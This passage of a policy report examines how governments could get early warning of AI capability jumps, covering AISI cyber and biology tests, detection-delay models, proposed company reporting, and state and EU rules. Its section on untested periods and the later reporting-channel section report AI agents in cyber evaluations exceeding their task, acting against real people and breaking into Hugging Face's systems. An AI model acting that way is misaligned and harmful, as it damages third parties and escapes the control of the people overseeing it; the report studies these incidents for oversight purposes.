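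Because the scheme counts its 30 days back from a model's release, the government could get access later than the developer's own staff, or not at all. If the scheme had covered Claude Mythos Preview and treated its announcement on 7 April as the release, the government's access would have begun on 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic's staff started using the model. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public, so the 30 days might never have started.

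### What the tests measure

AISI uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The challenges range from beginner to expert level, but each tests a skill in isolation, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates a site with industrial equipment.

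AISI asks models biology and chemistry questions and compares their scores with those of experts with a doctorate or similar experience. The experts scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. AISI reports that the best models are now far ahead of the experts in biology and that their performance in chemistry is catching up. Laboratory work takes more than knowledge, so AISI also tests whether models can plan experiments and solve practical problems.

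### A trend that sped up before Mythos

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was AISI's first public analysis of trends. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

For cyber skills, AISI calculates a time horizon similar to METR's, but for tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the estimated growth rate from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. A government that had expected a given cyber ability in two years would now expect it in about fourteen months.

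AISI therefore had evidence of faster progress about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it did not publish the February figure until 13 May, five weeks after the announcement, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anyone outside government who consulted AISI's published figures on 7 April would have found the slower rate.

The new estimate also measured an earlier jump late, because AISI needed more than a year of results to establish the growth rate since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even this faster trend. In May AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a still steeper trend.

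The estimate looks fairly reliable. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's software tasks give 4.2 months over a similar period. The estimate was good enough to justify preparing sooner, but nobody could have used it to predict a jump in April.

### When models reach the top of the scale

AISI measures a model's time horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to 80 percent. AISI can't find that length if the model succeeds at almost every task. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

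AISI could calculate a horizon for the model only by restricting it. Each attempt stops at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and AISI uses only a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools). These limits make old and new models comparable, but the results understate what a model can do, because an attacker can pay for more tokens and write a better scaffold. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, 40 times as many, and expects scores to keep rising beyond that.

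The early ranges could also overstate a model's abilities, because they had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off security alerts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI responded to both problems by building harder tests with better defences.

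Zero Energy is the hardest of these tests so far. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices that defenders recommend, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

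The range had taken five months to build. At AISI's February growth rate, the length of task models can handle more than doubles in that time, so a test that is far too hard when work on it begins may be too easy by the time it is ready. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

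A range that models always solve can still show progress if testers record the time and money each solution takes. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. The price of a successful attack can keep falling even after the success rate reaches 100 percent. It is also closer to what a government needs to know than the success rate is, because more people can afford cheap attacks.

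### Who knew about Mythos Preview, and when

The dates for Mythos Preview show how early government testers learned about a jump and how long everyone else waited.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff begin using an early version |
| Before 7 April | AISI tests an early version; Anthropic briefs senior US officials |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives a stronger version to its Project Glasswing partners |
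| Later in April | AISI publishes its first results |
| 13 May | AISI publishes results for a newer version |

Anthropic gave the model to government organisations to test for risks including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. If AISI received the model no earlier than Anthropic's own staff, the British government had at most six weeks' notice, which is enough time to issue urgent warnings but not to pass a new law.

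In the United States, Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) before announcing Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The NSA received the model, but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, did not. In June, two months after the announcement, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA was expected to get access soon. A group on the chat service Discord had been using the model without permission since 7 April, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). A briefing is useful, but an agency that wants to use the model to look for flaws in its own systems needs access to it.

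AISI published its first results after the announcement, so the public had no advance warning. Those results also described a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners had. The first version AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and failed at Cooling Tower. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

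With only ten attempts each, two versions that both succeed 45 percent of the time would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the result on The Last Ones could be chance. The first success at Cooling Tower and Epoch AI's finding that the April version was much stronger across several benchmarks make it more likely that the improvement was real. AISI concludes that its estimate of the frontier can change with a later version of the same model. A government that tests a model only once, early in its development, may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

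Anthropic gave software owners only a little time by withholding the model. GPT-5.5 was on sale sixteen days after the announcement, and it also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. On that range, it was as good as the model AISI first tested.

Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra followed a similar order seven months later. AISI tested a version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about five days later. AISI published its results on 1 December, roughly two weeks after the launch, and the NCSC issued an accompanying warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The public waited eighteen days after the tests ended for a figure on what the model can do. American firms wait as long for the Census Bureau's AI survey, which does not measure what models can do. Publishing before a launch would be harder, because it would reveal a company's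 unreleased product and tell attackers what is coming.

### Watching for simpler abilities

Testers can get earlier warning by looking for abilities that have to appear before the dangerous one. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call these precursory capabilities and define them as "but for" skills, simpler skills without which the dangerous action is impossible. One of their examples is emptying a vault. A thief has to be able to reach the vault and open it, so testers who see a model learn to open locks have some warning.

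Pistillo and Stix place these skills on a scale divided into zones. The scale ends at a red line, an ability that society considers unacceptable. A developer would report a precursory capability as soon as its own tests revealed it, before releasing the model. Government institutes such as AISI would receive the reports and exchange them with their counterparts abroad. As a model moved through the zones towards a red line, the institutes would protect the information more strictly and could eventually classify it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that companies could use the same zones to trigger their own safety measures.

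AISI's cyber ranges make it possible to sketch such a scale. The zones below are an illustration and do not come from Pistillo and Stix:

| Zone | Ability | Model in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | Completes half the steps of an attack on a weakly defended network | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 |
| Close | Completes the whole attack, at least sometimes | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
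| Red line | Breaks into a well-defended network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, results published in December 2026 |

Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22, but Opus 4.6 never completed an attack, so counting only complete attacks made Mythos Preview look like a sudden jump. With these zones, officials would have had a first signal about two months before Mythos Preview and most of a year before the results on Zero Energy.

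That record looks better than it should because it relies on hindsight, as some of the currency indicators did. To test the zones fairly, institutes would have to fix them in advance and count how often a model entered one without reaching the next within, say, a year.

A model could still reach a dangerous ability without first showing one of the skills thought necessary for it, much as the models on Zero Energy found routes that AISI had not planned. A large jump can also carry a model through several zones at once. The developer would then report them all on the same day, and the earlier zones would have given no extra warning time.

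### How sensitivity and frequency affect the delay

Even a model that has already crossed a red line may pass unnoticed for a while. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. They put danger on a single scale and treat a test result as a lower limit, because a test can show that a model has an ability but a failed test cannot prove that it lacks one. If tests are equally sensitive at every level beyond the threshold, then:

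chance of having noticed the crossing = 1 − e^(−r × d)

Here d is how far the AI system has gone beyond the threshold and r is the sensitivity of the tests. As d grows, the system can pass more of the tests, so testers are more likely to notice that it has crossed the threshold.

In one example, danger rises by one unit per time step, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 fit the published results. One step after danger crosses the threshold, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing is 86 percent for the sensitive set and 39 percent for the weak set. The average delay is 0.5 steps for the sensitive tests and 1.5 steps for the weak ones.

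To put this in months, suppose that one step takes 4.7 months, the doubling time AISI estimated in February. The delays are then about 2.3 and 7 months. An institute that tests only at intervals has to wait for the next round as well, which on average adds half the interval:

| | Sensitive tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every month | 3 months | 8 months |
| Testing every six months | 5 months | 10 months |

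In this example, more sensitive tests shorten the delay by about five months, while more frequent testing shortens it by two or three. An institute with weak tests would gain more by improving them than by running them more often. Once its tests are sensitive, most of the remaining delay comes from the time between rounds.

These averages leave out crossings that the tests never detect. Weak tests miss a little under 10 percent of crossings. Bova and colleagues then suppose that testers run out of hard tests one step past the threshold, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 from there on. The weak tests now miss 40 percent of crossings, and even the sensitive ones miss about 10 percent. AISI is in a similar position, with only six tasks that take eight hours or more.

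Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests close to the abilities of current models and tests well beyond them. If testers spent it all on very hard tests, they would lose track of the trend toward the threshold.

The months in the table are only illustrative. The mathematical model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, and nobody has worked out the sensitivity of real tests. Bova and colleagues expect that their stronger assumptions will not hold in practice. But the calculation shows why a government should ask its testers both whether they have found a dangerous model and how likely they would be to notice one.

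### When no test takes place

In the mathematical model, a test that nobody runs has a sensitivity of zero. AISI had such a gap in 2026, after AI agents with internet access went far beyond their task in a cyber evaluation and took action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. During the pause, it was least able to notice a jump in the most dangerous skills. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing at about the end of September, after tightening internet controls and starting to monitor tests as they run.

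A company can also decline to provide a model. Anthropic did not give AISI its later model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, and at first only selected American organisations could use it. A year earlier, Anthropic had said it gave government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information.

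The argument for voluntary access is that companies benefit from it. Government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards, and the company used the findings to strengthen them. NIST likewise says its agreements are meant to encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily. Cooperation probably gets testers closer to a model's development than a legal duty only to hand over a finished product would. But it also lets the company decide which governments get a warning. Britain had up to six weeks' notice of Mythos Preview, but its testers had to wait until after launch to test Mythos 5.1, so their findings could not change its safeguards before release.

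## What AI companies could be required to report

Government testers can examine a model only after its developer gives them access, and by then the developer's staff may have used it for weeks, as Anthropic's had with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes preliminary evidence from 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. AISI published its results for the model on the Zero Energy range on 1 December, almost four months after that first evidence.

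An unreleased model can also affect the pace of progress, because staff use it to build the next one. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show this effect. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge governments to consider making companies report standard figures on this contribution. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, among them Jack Clark, whose 2021 plan for monitoring AI had avoided private information altogether.

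### Scores of unreleased models

The most direct figure a company could report is its best model's score on an agreed set of tests, whether or not the model has been released. The score could be on a general index such as the ECI, with separate scores for dangerous capabilities. The company would test each model without its safeguards, no later than the day staff begin to use it. For Mythos Preview, a score reported on the day staff began to use it would have come six weeks before the announcement.

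The score can be too low if the company tests an early version or makes little effort to draw out the model's abilities. The test may also have too few difficult tasks to measure a highly capable model. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because that was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

A related figure is the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one, expressed in months of progress:

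gap = 12 × (internal score − public score) ÷ points gained per year

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on the Mythos jump, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, that gap represents about seven months of progress. Opus 4.6 was the company's best public model when staff began using Mythos Preview, so anyone judging Anthropic by its public models would have underestimated its progress by about that much.

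The gap also grows when a company delays a release for commercial or safety reasons, so a wide gap does not prove that a jump has occurred. A company that releases its models quickly could make a large jump and show almost no gap. The figure is most useful for deciding how much to trust public test results.

### The share of research done by AI

Companies already publish figures on how much of their work AI does, but they count different things. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI counts working time instead. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work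 for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

Nobody can convert these figures into one another, so a reporting rule would have to specify which definition companies must use. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should stop assuming slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic had passed that point by May if automation is measured by code, but was about halfway there in August if it is measured by work done with little supervision.

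The supervised-work figure is probably better to require than the share of code written by AI, because a company can raise that share without letting AI make any of the harder decisions. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced.

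A rise in AI's share of R&D work could come months before the models that result from it. But in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that many such figures are lagging indicators, because they record automation that has already happened. They also warn that the last few tasks may matter most. If a project has ten equally long steps and AI does nine of them almost instantly, nearly all the remaining time goes to the tenth, which people still do. Automating that step raises AI's share by only ten percentage points but removes the main remaining delay. They suggest that, as a cross-check, companies list the actions AI systems may take without human approval, such as starting a training run.

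### From faster coding to faster progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this means each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

A simple formula from economics shows why eight times the code does not mean eight times the research:

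research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the weight of coding in research. If a is one-third and the other work does not change, writing eight times as much code doubles research output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code rises only fourfold, and research output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

Doubling research output would not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on compute for experiments and on larger training runs. The commentary *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

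Researchers disagree widely about how much staff productivity must rise to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, and the company estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary speed-up at about fivefold. A government that received only the productivity figure could therefore conclude either that a doubling was close or that it was very far away.

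The productivity figure is doubtful when it comes from a staff survey. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and a gain of three times in speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated the benefit. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

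Controlled trials do not rely on people's impressions, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) paid software developers $50 an hour to do some tasks with AI and others without it. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had withheld tasks from the trial that they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and probably understated the gain from AI.

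### Gains in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much compute a company needs to reach a given level of performance. The reported figure would be a ratio:

efficiency gain = compute needed a year ago ÷ compute needed now

A company that needs half as much compute to reach the same test score has made a twofold efficiency gain. It can measure this gain by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs. Developers usually try a method in small experiments before they use it in a large training run, so this figure could rise months before a frontier model improves.

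Outsiders know very little about these gains. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so a tenfold saving in compute could take anywhere from less than seven months to about two years. Companies' own figures would narrow that range and show governments how soon they would need to change a compute threshold.

Small experiments can mislead, though, because some methods work better at larger scale. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. An efficiency gain also does not show that the best possible score has risen, since a company may only have found a way to reach an old score with less computation.

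### Where the compute goes

Companies could also be required to report what percentage of their chip-hours goes to training, experiments, testing, AI agents that work for their own staff, and serving customers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that companies already track compute closely, because they need to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. A large reservation could therefore reveal an unusual training run before it began.

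If internal agents took a growing share while the customers' share stayed the same, the company would probably be automating more of its research, but if both shares grew, it might simply be expanding.

The same data would help settle how far automation could speed up progress. Economists use the returns to research effort, r, to describe what would happen once AI did all the research. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the larger workforce more than offsets this difficulty, and slows if r is below 1.

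Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If those values held and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates are very uncertain, and improving them requires data on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents.

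Compute figures for one class of models can mislead when a company moves work to other models. After new security restrictions in August, OpenAI's reinforcement learning work on Astra-class models used 59.2 percent less chip capacity within a week. Work on other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the reduction. A regulator who saw only the Astra figure would have thought OpenAI had cut back sharply, although its total use had barely changed.

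Companies could instead report compute's share of all research spending, which would reveal less. A company that spent $9 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else would report 90 percent. A rise could mean that AI was replacing researchers, but it could also mean that chips had become more expensive.

### Forecasts made before training

Before a large training run, a company could file the score it expects, with a standard error, and later report the result:

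surprise = (actual score − forecast score) ÷ standard error

A company's forecast of a model's test scores is well suited to warning of a capability jump, because the forecasters know the method, the data and the compute. If they expect a jump, the forecast will be above the old trend, and officials will see it before training ends. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If the company doesn't expect the jump, the first test scores will show it.

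The design also limits cheating. A company that files a very high forecast to avoid surprises has already told the regulator to expect a jump. If it files a low forecast instead, its results will set off alarms later by exceeding it. The easiest way to cheat is to claim a very large standard error, but a regulator could detect that after several runs, because the results would consistently fall closer to the forecasts than the claimed error implies. A filing rule would also produce new forecasts with known outcomes every year. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

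Companies would need to file forecasts for individual dangerous skills as well as for general ability, because forecasts of general ability could miss a jump in a single skill, like Claude Opus 5's jump in writing exploits.

### A quarterly return that raises a flag

Suppose a company's best models have improved by 14 points a year, and it files this return:

| Item | Last quarter | This quarter |
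|---|---|---|
| Best internal model | 160 points | 169 points |
| Best public model | 158 points | 160 points |
| Forecast for the new internal model | | 164 points, standard error 1.5 |
| Training compute | | As planned |
| Complete attacks on a cyber range | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Efficiency gain, yearly rate | 3-fold | 5-fold |
| Research done by AI with little supervision | 20% | 22% |
| Compute used by internal AI agents | 12% | 13% |

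The new model's score of 169 was 3.3 standard errors above the forecast of 164, which had a standard error of 1.5. At the old pace, the best internal score would have been 163.5, so the company is 5.5 points, or almost five months, ahead of its trend. The gap between the company's internal and public models has grown from under two months to almost eight.

The other rows show that the company used no more compute than planned but its efficiency rose sharply, so a new method probably worked better at full scale than in small experiments. AI's share of the research hardly changed, which makes a one-off gain more likely than a steeper trend. If that share had risen to 45 percent, officials would have had more reason to prepare for another jump. In either case, the cyber result would justify calling the company immediately.

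If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a result will beat its forecast by more than two standard errors in about 2 percent of runs. With 20 large runs a year across all companies, that threshold would produce about one false alarm every two years. The rate would be higher if companies were overconfident in their forecasts.

A quarterly return would have come too late to warn of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had filed its return 15 days after the quarter ended on 31 March, the government would have received it eight days after Anthropic announced the model. A rule that required notice within days of a surprising score could have given the government almost six weeks' warning. Quarterly returns are better for following slower changes, such as AI's share of research.

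### What companies already disclose

In its system cards, Anthropic tests whether its models' scores have started rising faster, which comes close to a published alarm. But it needed results from later models to show that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. Before then, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump might have come from an increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

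METR had more access and reached a more worrying conclusion. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI's help.

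A one-time step also raises the average pace for a while. Adding Mythos Preview's 5.8 extra points to a normal year's 13.6 gives 1.4 times the usual gain. That would explain part of a doubling, or all of the acceleration at the low end of METR's estimates. Those estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The evidence for a faster pace at Anthropic is therefore good, but the size of the change is uncertain.

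That uncertainty makes a single threshold a poor basis for reporting. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report the company wrote in August. In the public version, the company wrote that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

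METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company had already met it. If Anthropic had been required to report its estimate and the range around it, rather than just whether it had crossed the threshold, readers would have known in August how close it was.

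### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to explain publicly how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. This requirement is the closest American law comes to the quarterly return above, but each company decides what to measure.

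New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster incident reports would not have revealed Mythos Preview's abilities, because a high test score does not count as a safety incident.

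Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Yearly audits are too infrequent to give warning, but auditors could check the figures companies reported during the year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that follow it estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. Of the four sets of rules, the code comes closest to requiring forecasts, though estimating when a model will pass a broad tier is much less precise than predicting a score. The full report on a model's risks is due only when the model goes on the market.

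| Rules | Closest to an indicator | Main omission for early warning |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use | No set tests, scores or measures of automation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No standard figures on AI research |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | No audits until 2028, and then only yearly |
| EU code of practice | Expected dates for reaching higher risk tiers; some data on training compute | No standard figures for AI's share of research, efficiency gains or the internal gap |

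Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal AI research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. The California law would need the smallest change, because the state already receives regular summaries and could ask for a standard table with each one.

### Secrecy, security and burden

Companies' strongest objection is that the most useful figures would also help their rivals. If one company learned that another had become five times as efficient, it would know that a better method existed and might look for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

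Confidential reporting to a government would answer much of this objection, since officials need the figures more than the public does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest publishing totals for the whole industry. These totals would show a general speed-up but could hide a jump at one company. If one of five companies were ten months ahead of its trend and the others were on theirs, the average lead would be only two months.

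Reporting could also create security risks. A list of unreleased models and their dangerous abilities would show thieves which company to attack, and detailed lists of what AI agents may do without approval could reveal weak points in a company's defences. Reporting scores without describing the methods, and only summarising permissions, would reduce the risk. Some risk would remain because a high exploit-writing score is itself useful to thieves.

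Some indicators would be much harder to report than others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that reporting compute's share of research spending would need only straightforward accounting, while measuring efficiency gains may require training extra models. Tracking how often AI-written code later proves faulty would need new systems. Much of the other information already exists. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report relied on internal research tests, internal monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey, none of them public. The main new work would be agreeing on common definitions.

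When reporting is voluntary, the company that goes first is at a disadvantage, because its rivals learn from its figures and regulators may react to them. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. Legally requiring all frontier developers to report would largely solve it. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to publicly track how far AI is automating its own improvement.

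A legal duty to report would not make the figures accurate. A company that feared intervention could understate how much of its research is done by AI, and most of these figures come from records that only the company holds. Outside researchers can check some of the figures, as METR did at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, but that Anthropic invited it.

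## Who would collect the data and what would set off an alarm

A statistics office could not raise an alarm about a dangerous AI model, because doing so would reveal what one company had found. Its trained staff and reputation for keeping answers secret would help it collect figures from a handful of AI companies, but Principle 6 of the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics requires it to keep each person's or company's answers strictly confidential and to use them only for statistics. If a developer reported that its unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, the statisticians could not pass this on to the country's cyber agency.

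### How a survey of five companies disappears

Publishing only totals would not solve the problem, because statistics offices also withhold totals that would let readers work out one company's answer. The rules vary by country, but a typical office requires at least three companies to contribute to each figure and limits the share that the largest can contribute. The table uses invented answers from five frontier developers to show the effect of a three-company minimum and an 85 percent limit on the combined share of the two largest.

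| Figure | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Share of two largest | What the office publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used by internal AI agents (thousands) | 600 | 300 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1,000 | 90% | Nothing |
| Complete attacks on a cyber range | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% | Nothing |
| New models far above forecast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | Nothing |
| Research staff | 900 | 800 | 700 | 500 | 400 | 3,300 | 52% | 3,300 |

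The rules usefully keep one company from working out another's figures. Company B knows that it used 300,000 chips, so if the office published the total of one million, B could work out that A used at most 700,000, which is within 17 percent of A's real figure. But the rules let the office publish only the number of research staff, which is almost no help in detecting a jump. The office withholds the figures that would reveal the jump because it happened at one company, as jumps usually do at first.

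Some countries let a company waive this protection, though a company with alarming results has little reason to. A government could also exempt AI developers from the confidentiality rules. That would do more harm than good if it made other firms doubt that their own answers would stay confidential, since the Census Bureau's AI survey depends on about 20,000 of them answering voluntarily.

Statisticians would still be useful advisers to whoever ran the alarm. They could write a single definition of "research done by AI", which Anthropic and OpenAI currently measure in different ways. They could draw a random sample of a company's projects for inspectors to examine, so that the company doesn't choose the examples. They also know how to check a company's reported figures against other records, such as comparing its reported computing with its electricity bills. When a definition has to change,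 they can use the old and new versions side by side for a few months, so that nobody mistakes the change for a jump in capability.

### Where the reports could go instead

An AI institute such as Britain's AISI or America's CAISI has the expertise to judge a test result, and developers already give it models. But it cannot order them to, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI until after launch. A regulator could demand the data and fine companies that hide it, but companies tend to tell a regulator as little as the law allows. An intelligence agency can keep secrets and can compare American models with foreign ones. But its warnings may be too secret to share with a hospital, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep a newly found software flaw for its own use.

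A shared reporting channel could connect these bodies. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes one with three roles. Finders, who can be company staff, government testers or independent researchers, notice a dangerous ability and report it. A government coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to defenders, the agencies and companies that can act on them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the same roles and adds that developers should have their own response plans ready and a clear way for outsiders to report what they find.

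The model for this is how security researchers report software flaws privately, so that the owner can fix them before attackers learn of them. An incident in summer 2026 shows why a channel open to outsiders could help with AI. A former head of the US cyber agency CISA writes in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) that OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. Each company knew only part of what had happened, and a coordinator who received reports from both could have made the connection.

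The channel would be cheap. Kraprayoon and colleagues budget $8 million a year for 15 staff and their systems to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each employee would deal with more than one report a week, so the office would need a good way to tell urgent reports from routine ones.

Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to put the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, mainly because companies already had to report there under President Biden's executive order. They warned that a new administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it seven months later. They also considered CISA, which has long shared warnings with industry; the Department of Energy, which has classified laboratories; and the institute that is now CAISI. CAISI looks like the best host today because it has agreements with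 five large developers and belongs to an agency that does not regulate them, so companies have less to fear from telling it bad news. Another agency would have to enforce any legal duty to report.

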